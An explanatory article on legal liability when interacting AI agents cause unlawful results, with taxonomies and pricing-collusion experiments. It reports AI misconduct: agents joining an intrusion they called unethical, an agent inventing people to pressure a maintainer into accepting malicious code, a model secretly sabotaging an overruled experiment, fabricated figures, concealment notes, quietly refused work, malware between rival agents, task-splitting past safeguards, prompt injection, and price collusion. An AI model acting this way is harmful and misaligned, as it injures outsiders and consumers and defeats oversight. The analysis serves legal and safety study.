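# How interacting AI agents can produce unlawful outcomes: the channels and their legal consequences

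## What does it mean for AI agents to break the law together?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent told to book a trip will search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies already use agents in finance and logistics, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents. Occasionally, their interactions lead to something that would be illegal if people had done it on purpose, such as price-fixing or a break-in at another company's servers. Criminologists, economists, computer scientists and lawyers have begun to study how this happens and who should be held responsible when no person planned it.

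Two or more agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system, and the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle online, and each owner, as a principal, has told their own pricing agent to earn as much as it can. If both shops sell through a platform where agents can message each other, one agent could propose that they both hold the price at $40. The agents can also interact through an environment they share, such as the public pages that show their prices, which leaves no correspondence in their records. For example, the first agent cuts its price to $38, the second reads the new price a minute later and cuts to $37, and the first responds in turn, so each changes what the other does next.

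Before large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots), researchers mostly studied agents that started with no knowledge and learned a single task by trial and error. Agents built on language models start with knowledge and values from training, and they adjust to one another as they interact, without any change to the underlying model. The criminologist Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, thinks this makes their interactions harder to predict, especially when a developer keeps its training data secret.

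### Deviant, unlawful, criminal

Campedelli distinguishes deviant, unlawful and criminal conduct. Deviant conduct breaks an accepted norm, unlawful conduct breaks a binding legal rule, and criminal conduct breaks a rule of criminal law. All criminal conduct is therefore unlawful, and all unlawful conduct is deviant, but much deviant conduct is lawful.

The kettle shops offer an example of each. Suppose the two agents watch each other's pages and, without communicating, settle at a price well above what competition would produce. Customers lose money, but the agents may not have broken any law. Campedelli's example of mere deviance is a pair of agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. If the agents pool customers' browsing histories to work out who will pay more, in breach of privacy rules, that is unlawful, but usually a matter for a regulator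 or a civil court. If one agent breaks into the other shop's server to read tomorrow's price list, that is the kind of act that criminal statutes on computer intrusion prohibit.

The grade determines who can respond to the harm. Police and prosecutors can act on crimes, and regulators and injured parties can act on other breaches of law. When agents have only departed from a norm, customers may lose money and still have nobody to sue. Much of the harm that agents can collectively do to people is of this last kind, so a study that looked only for crimes would miss it. Campedelli adds that deviant patterns can give early warning of worse ones.

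Deviance is also not always regrettable. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes an experiment inside the AI company Anthropic in which one agent, assigned to invent new ways for AI models to misbehave, declined. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined. The usual performance figures looked normal, and the staff took three days to notice. The agents had collectively deviated from what their principal wanted, but no law was involved, and Anthropic neither condemned nor endorsed the refusal.

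### The act and the mental element

Most crimes consist of an act (*actus reus*), which can be a failure to act, and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the offence requires. A person who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is their own, has done the act of theft without the mental element, and so has not committed theft. Some offences require no fault, but for serious ones a prosecutor normally has to prove both parts.

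Even a single agent is hard to fit into this scheme. The act has to be voluntary, and scholars disagree on whether software can act voluntarily, as King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*. The mental element is even harder to apply. The more an agent decides for itself, the more likely it is that the agent commits the forbidden act while any guilty mind has to be found in a human, who may not have one. An agent can also be so complex that the person who built or deployed it neither knew nor could predict what it would do. King and colleagues cite the legal scholar Williams's warning that if people can escape liability by not knowing, they have a reason to avoid finding out.

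King and colleagues illustrate the gap with a simulated stock market. While learning by trial and error, a trading agent placed some false orders. The orders misled other traders and made the agent money, which reinforced the behavior. Traders call this spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one never intends to carry out. The definition of market manipulation they use requires an intention to deceive. It is hard to say who had that intention here, because a programmer can build such an agent by telling it only to seek profit.

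With several agents, both the act and the mental element get harder to establish. The act may be spread across the agents, and King and colleagues note that individually neutral actions can add up to a criminal one. To establish the mental element in human groups, courts can often rely on a common plan. A getaway driver never enters the bank but knows what the others are doing inside, and that knowledge ties the driver to the robbery. The owners of the two kettle shops have no such plan. Each knows only the instruction given to their own agent, so neither had the high price in mind. An investigator reconstructing what happened faces what Campedelli calls a two-layered black box, because the workings of each agent and the interactions between them are both opaque.

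### How the idea developed

Criminologists have used AI since the 1980s, chiefly to forecast crime, but research on AI as a participant in crime is much newer. In October 2017, King and colleagues searched five academic databases for each area of crime in a standard English practitioners' handbook. They found nothing significant for nine of the areas, including conspiracy, the offence of planning a crime together. Their article, published online in 2019 and in a journal issue in 2020, introduced the term "AI-Crime". It also listed emergence among the general threats, meaning that agents interacting in ordinary ways might arrive at coordinated plans nobody had designed.

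Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, divide AI crime into three classes. People commit crimes *with* AI when they use it as a tool, for instance to imitate someone's voice. They commit crimes *against* AI when they attack the system; researchers showed, for example, that stickers on road signs could make self-driving cars ignore speed limits. In crimes *by* AI, the machine carries out the forbidden act, and any human involvement is indirect.

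Their first example of a crime by AI involved a single program. In 2014 the Swiss art collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik set up the Random Darknet Shopper, which bought random items from an illicit online market and had them posted to a gallery. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, gave its budget as $100 a time. Its purchases included ten ecstasy tablets, according to Engadget's *The Darknet-shopping robot has been released by Swiss police* (2015), and the police seized them all. The artists had already told a newspaper that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code", a statement repeated in Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015). Prosecutors let the matter go on the ground that the work had prompted a reasonable public debate. Accounts differ on whether they had charged anyone first. Vice reported that they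 never charged the artists, while a translator's note in the 2026 Portuguese edition of Hayward and Maas says that both the artists and the software faced charges that were later dropped. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, used the case to test whether a machine can meet the conditions of criminal liability. The case is fairly simple legally, though, because it involved one program, which was hardly an agent since it chose at random, and one set of owners, who had sent it to buy from a drug market and said they would answer for it.

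Campedelli's article of November 2025 moved the discussion from single machines to groups. He called for a "criminology of machines" that would study how agents behave towards one another, and he distinguished cases where a person sets agents up to do wrong from cases where the wrongdoing emerges from their interaction. He had noticed that a survey of multi-agent risks, nearly a hundred pages long, never used the word "criminology". Tacconelli's *The Rise of Machine Criminology* similarly argues for shifting the focus from who is liable to why machines offend.

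Campedelli's most important claim is that a group's conduct cannot be inferred from the conduct of its members. Each agent may follow its user's wishes and behave decently on its own, and the group may still do harm. Hayward and Maas mention a simple example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more. Neither rule is unreasonable, since a seller with a good reputation might well be able to charge a premium. But each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or 1.287, so a book that starts at $40 passes a million dollars in the forty-first round. Anyone who tested either program against a rival with a steady price would have seen nothing wrong.

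The claim holds in the sense that the outcome follows from the members together with how they respond to one another, and testing them one at a time leaves out those responses. A person can work out on paper what two fixed rules will do together, but nobody has such rules for agents built on language models. The flies example also involved no broken law, and it doesn't show how often such spirals cause real harm. Campedelli had little evidence on that point in 2025. The real-world cases he listed all came from before the present generation of AI, and the rest were experiments or demonstrations.

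In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to a sustained effort by one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though the code-sharing site GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. This was mainly a single-agent case, like the shopping bot, but an agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts. Those agents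 were interacting through a shared environment, as the kettle agents do through a price page.

Lemieux and Abouzeid sorted the incidents of 2026 into eight types, only three of which involve more than one agent. One of those three is the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their collection includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish, so it cannot show how common each type is.

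### Can something without a mind break a rule?

One objection to saying that AI agents break the law is that a machine has no beliefs or desires, so it cannot know a rule and depart from it as a person can. On this view, a machine can no more be deviant than a roof tile that falls on a passer-by. Campedelli acknowledges that this is close to the standard view in philosophy, on which agency depends on mental states. He sides with a rival tradition, represented by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which judges agency by whether an observer can see that a thing interacts with its surroundings, acts without step-by-step direction and adapts. Unlike a roof tile, which meets none of these criteria, a pricing agent meets them to a degree.

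Lemieux and Abouzeid take the same view and make it more precise. They define deviance as breaking a rule held by a specific audience, whether the user who set the task, the developer, or the outsider whose system the agent entered. Judging a case requires the rule, the audience and a record of the conduct. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they are describing its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, and make no claim about whether the agent has a mind.

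An episode at Anthropic suggests that the separation works in practice. In July 2026 the company reported that its models had reached real organisations' systems during security exercises. It mainly blamed the faulty test set-up, partly because the models had stated in their traces that they were in a simulation. In September it decided that this reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. This changed the explanation of why the models acted, but not the finding that they had reached other people's systems.

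The reply is convincing for deviance and for legal rules that apply regardless of fault. It does not extend to most crimes, because they require somebody to have had a guilty mind. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept this, and call the systems they study "deviant, not criminal". Where a crime requires a guilty mind, a prosecutor has to look for it among the people who built, instructed or deployed the agents, and may not find it if the agents produced the result between them.

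## By which channels can interacting agents produce an unlawful result?

How hard it is to find a person with a guilty mind depends on the channel, which is the way the agents' interaction led to the unlawful result. Researchers have sorted such cases by what people intended, by how the agents' goals relate to one another, and by the way the agents departed from a rule and who could see it.

### Sorting by what people intended

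Campedelli distinguishes maliciously aligned systems from unplanned emergent deviance. In a maliciously aligned system, a person deliberately uses the agents' design, training data or deployment to make them pursue an illicit goal. The agents do what their maker wants, so in engineering terms the system is working correctly. In unplanned emergent deviance, the wrongdoing arises from the agents' interaction without anyone having designed it.

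A criminal may plant one malicious agent in a network of ordinary ones, where it spreads bad behavior, or may build a whole system for crime and give each agent a specialised job. Campedelli imagines a system that robs bank customers, in which one agent searches social media for people who are easy to fool, another befriends them, a third extracts their passwords, and a fourth moves the money. Such schemes used to be limited to well-funded groups because capable models were expensive to train. Campedelli expects smaller and cheaper models to make them possible for mid-level criminal groups, and even for individuals.

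He classes two examples as emergent: pricing agents that drift into collusion, and simulated attackers and defenders that escalate. He adds a hypothetical case in which a firm legitimately deploys a network of AI financial assistants, which learn from one another to exploit loopholes or mislead clients.

In a malicious system, the criminal aim comes from people, so the developer, gang or state agency that supplied it is fairly directly responsible. Campedelli considers the outcome more predictable than in emergent deviance, because the agents are carrying out a plan, and the authorities' main task is to catch the people misusing the technology. Emergent deviance comes from the agents' autonomy and from how they adapt to each other, and it may appear only under particular conditions. Human responsibility for it is indirect and spread over many people, and regulators may find nobody to hold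 to account.

Planned and emergent harms probably differ less in predictability than this suggests. A gang that builds a team of fraud agents cannot foresee what they will do together any better than a bank can with its own agents. If agents built to drain accounts also bring down a payment network, the same episode includes both planned theft and emergent damage to the network.

### Sorting by goals and by rules

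The long survey of multi-agent risks that never mentions criminology takes no account of criminal purpose in its main classification. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, look at whether people want the agents to cooperate or to compete, and at how far the agents' goals coincide. This gives three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
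- Conflict: agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate, although some could do better without making others worse off.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

A simulated driving experiment demonstrates miscoordination. One model was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, although each was following the rules it had learned. Versions without the special training failed in 2 of 40. An example of conflict is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

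This classification helps an engineer decide what to fix, since better communication may cure miscoordination but make collusion worse. It is less useful to a lawyer, because collusion covers both two kettle shops whose prices converge without any communication, which may be lawful, and a price agreement between their owners, which may be a crime. Hammond and colleagues recognise this difficulty and note that existing law may not cover every form of collusion between AI systems. They also list seven risk factors that can cause any of the failures, including the spread of errors through a network and feedback between systems that adapt to one another.

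Lemieux and Abouzeid start from incidents and sort them into eight types, based on the direction in which agents departed from a rule and who could see the departure.

| Type | Example | Agents involved | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental boundary crossing | An agent that cannot download data normally probes the provider's site for weaknesses | One | Mostly open |
| Collective boundary crossing | The Hugging Face intrusion | Many, together | Open among the agents, hidden from people |
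| Fabrication towards the principal | A model invents nine figures and presents them as copied from a chart | One | Hidden |
| Self-propagating norms | A model leaves notes telling its later self to conceal mistakes | One, over time | Hidden on instruction |
| Quiet under-pursuit | The refusal that spread through Anthropic's shared notebook | Several, together | Hidden behind normal performance figures |
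| Principal-conflict intervention | A model, overruled about an experiment, secretly makes it fail while appearing to succeed | One | Open or hidden |
| Coercion of outsiders | An agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who had closed its code submission | One | Published or deceptive |
| Emergent coordination | Pricing agents reach high prices without agreeing to | Several, in parallel | Open |

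The visibility column is useful for prevention. It suggests, for example, that people might have caught the Hugging Face intrusion by reading the agents' messages to each other. But the types do not correspond to legal categories, and Lemieux and Abouzeid did not intend them to. Among the three that involve several agents, only the intrusion was plainly the sort of act that criminal statutes prohibit.

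### What sorting by intent leaves out

Of the three schemes, only Campedelli's shows an investigator where to look for a culprit. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly divides the harm that agents initiate by whether the operator was benign or malicious. But criminal law recognises several states of mind between wanting a result and having no idea that it might happen.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four culpable mental states. Suppose a company's research agents break into a competitor's server.

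- The owner acts *purposely* if the break-in is what they wanted.
- The owner acts *knowingly* if they only wanted a market report but were practically certain that the agents would break in to get it.
- The owner acts *recklessly* if they had seen the agents probing other companies' servers and left them running, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
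- The owner acts *negligently* if they never noticed the risk but should have, and the failure to notice was a gross departure from reasonable care.

Campedelli's malicious category covers the owner who wanted the break-in. The reckless owner designed nothing illicit and therefore falls into the emergent category, along with an owner who could not have foreseen the break-in. The lack of a category for recklessness is a serious omission. Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of recklessness is enough when a statute does not specify a state of mind, so a person can commit a crime through agents whose conduct nobody planned.

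According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an OpenAI team noticed problematic behavior in late May, before the July intrusion, the company responded inadequately, and OpenAI later acknowledged that this had contributed to the incident. A prosecutor would examine these facts, and calling the intrusion "unplanned" draws attention away from them. But they do not establish recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware of a serious risk of this kind and disregarded it, and many intrusion offences require intentional access.

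The label also covers two very different kinds of agent behavior. A simple pricing program that learns by trial and error can end up keeping prices high even though nothing in it describes a cartel. The attack at Hugging Face was unplanned only in the sense that no human planned it, since the agents themselves made plans. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway, and that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments in the cheating effort from which the attack grew.

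Whether the agents write down a plan affects the case against the people behind them, even if a court would not find a guilty mind in the agents either way. A written plan is something the owner could have read in time, which makes it easier to argue that the owner knew of the danger or should have. A pricing program that stores only prices and profits gives its owner no such warning.

The criminal may also be an outsider who manipulates an agent through prompt injection. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a browsing agent that follows an instruction an attacker has placed on a web page and starts sending the attacker data. The attacker intended the theft, but the operator is innocent and nobody built the agent for crime. A search limited to the agent's owner and developer would therefore miss the attacker.

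### Five mechanisms and their legal consequences

The next table sorts cases by mechanism and lists the likely legal consequence of each separately. It is a new synthesis of the works discussed here, and no court or legislature has adopted it.

In the table, an agent *represents* the unlawful result if its instructions, messages or reasoning trace describe that result, whether or not they call it unlawful. These records can mislead, because a reasoning trace does not always accurately reflect why a model acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid have high confidence that AI agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, but only medium confidence in any explanation of why they did so. An *offence of agreement*, such as conspiracy or price-fixing, is one where the agreement itself is a central part of what the law forbids.

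| Mechanism | Do the agents communicate? | Does any agent represent the unlawful result? | Likely legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel learning | No. Each observes the effects of the others' actions | Usually not | Often no breach. An offence of agreement if the people behind the agents agreed |
| Spread through a shared channel | Yes, by messages, files or notes | Often, at least some of them | A crime of intent only if a person had the required state of mind. Otherwise recklessness, negligence or strict liability, depending on the rule |
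| Splitting of a task | Usually, by passing on pieces of work | Perhaps the one that divides the task. The others need not | A crime of intent for a person who split it in order to do wrong. Otherwise negligence or strict liability |
| Rivalry and fast feedback | Not necessarily. They react to each other's moves | Sometimes harm to a rival, rarely the total damage | Negligence or strict liability, and sometimes no breach |
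| A planted criminal aim | Varies | Usually the planted agent | A crime of intent for whoever planted it. Also an offence of agreement if several people planned it |

Parallel learning is the hardest channel for the law to address, because there may be no agreement to prosecute. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that when many pricing bots act side by side, a court may find no mind to examine for intent and no communication to trace back to a person. This changes if the shop owners met beforehand and chose the program together to keep prices up, because there is then an agreement between people.

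When an agent posts a technique or plan in a shared channel, every agent that reads the channel can use it. Messages between agents are not in themselves a conspiracy under the *Model Penal Code*, though they may look much like one, because the Code's definition of a person lists human beings, corporations and associations but not software. The messages may still be good evidence of what the agents' owners could have known.

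When a task is split up, legal responsibility depends heavily on who split it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that had Anthropic's model Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The group knew what the subtasks were for, so the case also belongs in the row for a planted aim. Subtasks can also go to people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire workers through online job platforms without telling them the purpose of the job. A worker's liability would probably depend on what they knew, because criminal law treats an unwitting helper as an "innocent agent" of the person who uses them. If the user's instruction was lawful and an AI agent devised the criminal plan, there may be no guilty person for whom the worker was acting.

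Rivalry between agents can cause both planned and unplanned harm. Anderson also describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it into different programming languages. They tried to stop one another, sometimes with self-replicating malware, so harming a rival was part of an agent's plan. In a market where programs react to each other's trades within milliseconds, a price can collapse even if no program planned or predicted it.

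The people harmed are often not party to any contract the agents' owners have signed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that any remedy must then come from the common law, the law developed by judges. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has left open how contracts that divide risk in advance would interact with negligence when several AI agents are involved. The table's entries for negligence are therefore less settled than those for intentional crime.

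The five mechanisms can combine, and they do not cover every case. For example, two self-driving cars might block an ambulance because they learned different conventions, even though they are not rivals and no plan spread between them. A court would probably treat this as an ordinary case of a badly designed or badly tested product.

### Placing a new case

Five questions are enough to place most cases in a row and to find the likely legal consequence.

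1. Would one agent alone have produced the result? If so, the case belongs with single-agent failures, however many other agents were present.
2. Did any person want the result? If so, there is a planted criminal aim, and the investigation should start with that person, who may be an outsider.
3. How did the agents affect one another? They may have observed the effects of each other's actions, passed on a plan, passed on pieces of work, or countered each other's moves.
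4. Does the record of any agent describe the result? The answer indicates what the people in charge could have discovered.
5. What does the legal rule require, and what did the people behind the agents know? A rule may require intent, an agreement or carelessness, or it may require only the act.

The question about one agent alone follows a rule that Hammond and colleagues set for their survey, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Suppose that 50 agents each send a website 2,000 requests a minute, for a total of 100,000, and the site fails at 60,000. The right test is to keep one agent and remove the other 49, which leaves 2,000 requests and a working site. An easy mistake is to remove only one agent. The other 49 would still send 98,000 requests and the site would still fail, so each agent would seem not to have caused the failure.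 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the legal difficulty in such cases, which is that many reasonable actions add up to harm and the victim has no decisive contributor to pursue.

The lone agent should also have the same resources as the group, or the comparison only shows that more computing achieves more. In Anthropic tests that Anderson cites, groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents when the researchers controlled for how much text the models processed. In the Hugging Face case, the group seems to have achieved more than a lone agent would have with equal resources. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

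An invented case shows how the questions apply. A dairy's manager runs two agents to handle the waste water from washing equipment. The tank agent controls the storage tank and is instructed never to let it overflow. The haulage agent books lorries to take the waste away and is instructed to keep costs down. Both write in a shared log. One Friday, with the tank nearly full, the haulage agent finds that a lorry on Monday would cost half as much, so it books that one and notes in the log that the tank has a relief valve. The tank agent reads the note and opens the valve on Saturday night. The valve drains into a stream, and the waste kills the fish at a fish farm. Only the haulage agent has the site plan, which shows where the valve leads, but it never checked that part of the plan.

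This is a case of task splitting, although nobody divided the work to hide anything. Neither agent would have polluted the stream alone. If there had been a lorry on Friday, the tank agent would have had no reason to touch the valve, and the haulage agent could not operate it. One could test this by giving both jobs and the site plan to a single agent and seeing whether it still opens the valve. The manager wanted cheap haulage and a tank that did not overflow, and did not want to pollute anything. The agents exchanged facts about the job, but no plan to pollute. The logs and traces contain no record of waste entering the stream.

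The legal consequence depends on which rule applies. If discharging waste into a stream is an offence regardless of fault, the dairy has committed it, but a charge of deliberate pollution would fail. The fish farmer could also sue for negligence by arguing that a careful manager would have found out where the valve led before letting software open it.

Small changes to the facts could change the legal outcome. If the same thing had happened in the spring, and the manager had read the fish farmer's complaint and left the agents running, the mechanism would be the same, but the manager might be reckless and so guilty of a more serious offence. If the haulage agent had written in the log that the valve led to the stream and that nobody would notice before Monday, and the tank agent had followed the suggestion, a plan would have spread through a shared channel. A manager who never read the log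 would then have to explain why not. If the manager had given the agents their instructions in the hope that they would find the valve, the criminal aim would be the manager's, and the charge of deliberate pollution could succeed.

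## How do pricing agents reach cartel prices without being told to?

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to keep prices high. Pricing agents can reach similar prices without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. The usual explanation is that the same sellers compete repeatedly, so a seller that cuts its price will face a response from its rival.

### Why a price cut can fail to pay

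Suppose each of the two kettle shops sets either a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 a day if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low price. If only one shop charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 16, while the other earns 2.

If the shops competed only once, both would charge the low price. Against a high-priced rival, a shop earns 16 by cutting its price and 10 by keeping it high. Against a low-priced rival, it earns 6 by cutting and 2 by keeping its price high. Cutting is better in both cases, even though each shop would earn 10 instead of 6 if neither cut.

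The calculation changes if the shops compete every day, with no known last day. Suppose each charges the high price until the other cuts, then charges the low price forever. A shop that cuts gains 6 today but loses 4 on every later day, because it then earns 6 instead of 10. Whether the cut pays depends on how much the shop values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit earned tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today, and the same profit the day after is worth 8.1.

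The two courses of action are then worth:

- Keeping the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)
- Cutting it: 16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

High prices last if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.6. At a δ of 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 20 and cutting is worth 22, so the shop cuts. At 0.7, keeping it high is worth about 33 and cutting is worth 30.

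*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the threshold, which is the undercutter's profit minus the high-price profit, divided by the undercutter's profit minus the low-price profit. In the kettle example, this is (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6. Its analysis also covers rivals that sometimes miss a price cut. If the rival notices only half the time, the threshold in the kettle example rises to 0.75. Public price pages therefore make high prices easier to sustain, because every cut is visible. Frequent repricing also helps, because a shop that changes its prices every hour values the next hour's profit almost as much as this hour's, so δ is close to 1.

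None of this requires the shops to communicate. But the calculation only shows that high prices can last once both shops are charging them. Low prices can last too, since neither shop gains by raising its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which outcome a particular learning process will reach. Researchers have had to find that out by experiment.

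### Programs that learn by trial and error

In a widely cited experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices.

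The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random to gather information, and it does this less and less as time passes. After each period it corrects the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The learning rate, α, determines how far one result can move the estimate. Suppose the old estimate was 100, the program has just earned 10, and the best estimate in the new row is 110. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the values in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 104.5), or about 102.2.

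Retaliation affects the table through the last term. If the rival usually responds to a price cut with a low price of its own, a cut leads to a row with low estimates. This lowers the estimate for cutting, and after enough repetitions it falls below the estimate for keeping the price up. The program then keeps its price up, although nobody has given it a rule about threats or agreements.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index of profit gain:

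profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Monopoly profit is what each seller would earn if a single owner set all the prices to maximise total profit. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If each kettle shop would earn 6 under full competition and 10 under monopoly, and the shops actually earn 9 on average, the index is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.75.

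With two sellers, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment, it fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, because a poor program may fail to discover that a price cut would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this happened in an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which programs with no memory of past actions held back output even more than programs with memory. They therefore tested for retaliation by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

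The retaliation was milder than in the kettle example, where it lasted forever. Permanent retaliation would have worked poorly for programs that sometimes choose prices at random, because the first random cut would have trapped both at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make retaliation work. When they lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Programs that could not remember past prices also made only small gains. This is strong evidence that retaliation kept prices high in the main experiment, since programs that were merely bad at finding profitable price cuts would probably have missed them in these tests too.

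### Agents built on language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights that it could read in the next period. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also software.

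Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the average profit was 28.6, or 0.55 on the profit-gain index.

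The two groups knew the same things about customers. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents given either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. A shop owner could easily write either wording without thinking about rivals.

The agents' written plans offer some evidence of why they kept prices up. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and Fish and colleagues classed 221 of those as about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The effect is modest, and the researchers also erased the agent's other notes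 each time, so the new sentence was not the only change. Still, the result suggests that the plans influence prices.

An owner who supervises an agent by reading a sample of its plans could easily miss the concern about price wars, because fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned one. Asking the model directly may not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its help with pricing would lead to collusion, the answer was no.

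A newer model, GPT-5.2, showed the same tendency when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 using the profitability wording. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43. This is well above the competitive level, though lower than GPT-4 reached with the same wording.

Whether pricing agents reach cartel prices also depends on how their owners connect them to the market. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which the goods are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price each period. In another set-up, the agents saw only a summary of how their own past prices had performed, and every 25 periods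 they set the probabilities with which software drew their prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

Markets that mixed different set-ups sometimes produced a third pattern. One agent held a high price, and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win some sales. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep their prices above cost. Someone auditing a pricing agent would therefore need to know what data it receives and how often it acts, as well as which model it uses and what its instructions say.

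Sellers of several products can also avoid competing by dividing the products among themselves. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents did this when they chose how much of each product to sell.

### Agents that can send messages

The agents described so far could affect one another only through their actions in the market. When researchers let agents message one another, the agents often make explicit agreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each sought its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

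Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing hard. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic did not publish it.

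*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment with 13 models from several developers. Three buyers and three sellers traded in a simulated auction for eight rounds. The agents could send messages, but their instructions did not suggest any use for the channel and allowed them to stay silent. Sellers built on every model proposed minimum prices or took turns winning the best trades. One GPT-4o agent messaged another seller to set out an arrangement in which each would win alternate rounds.

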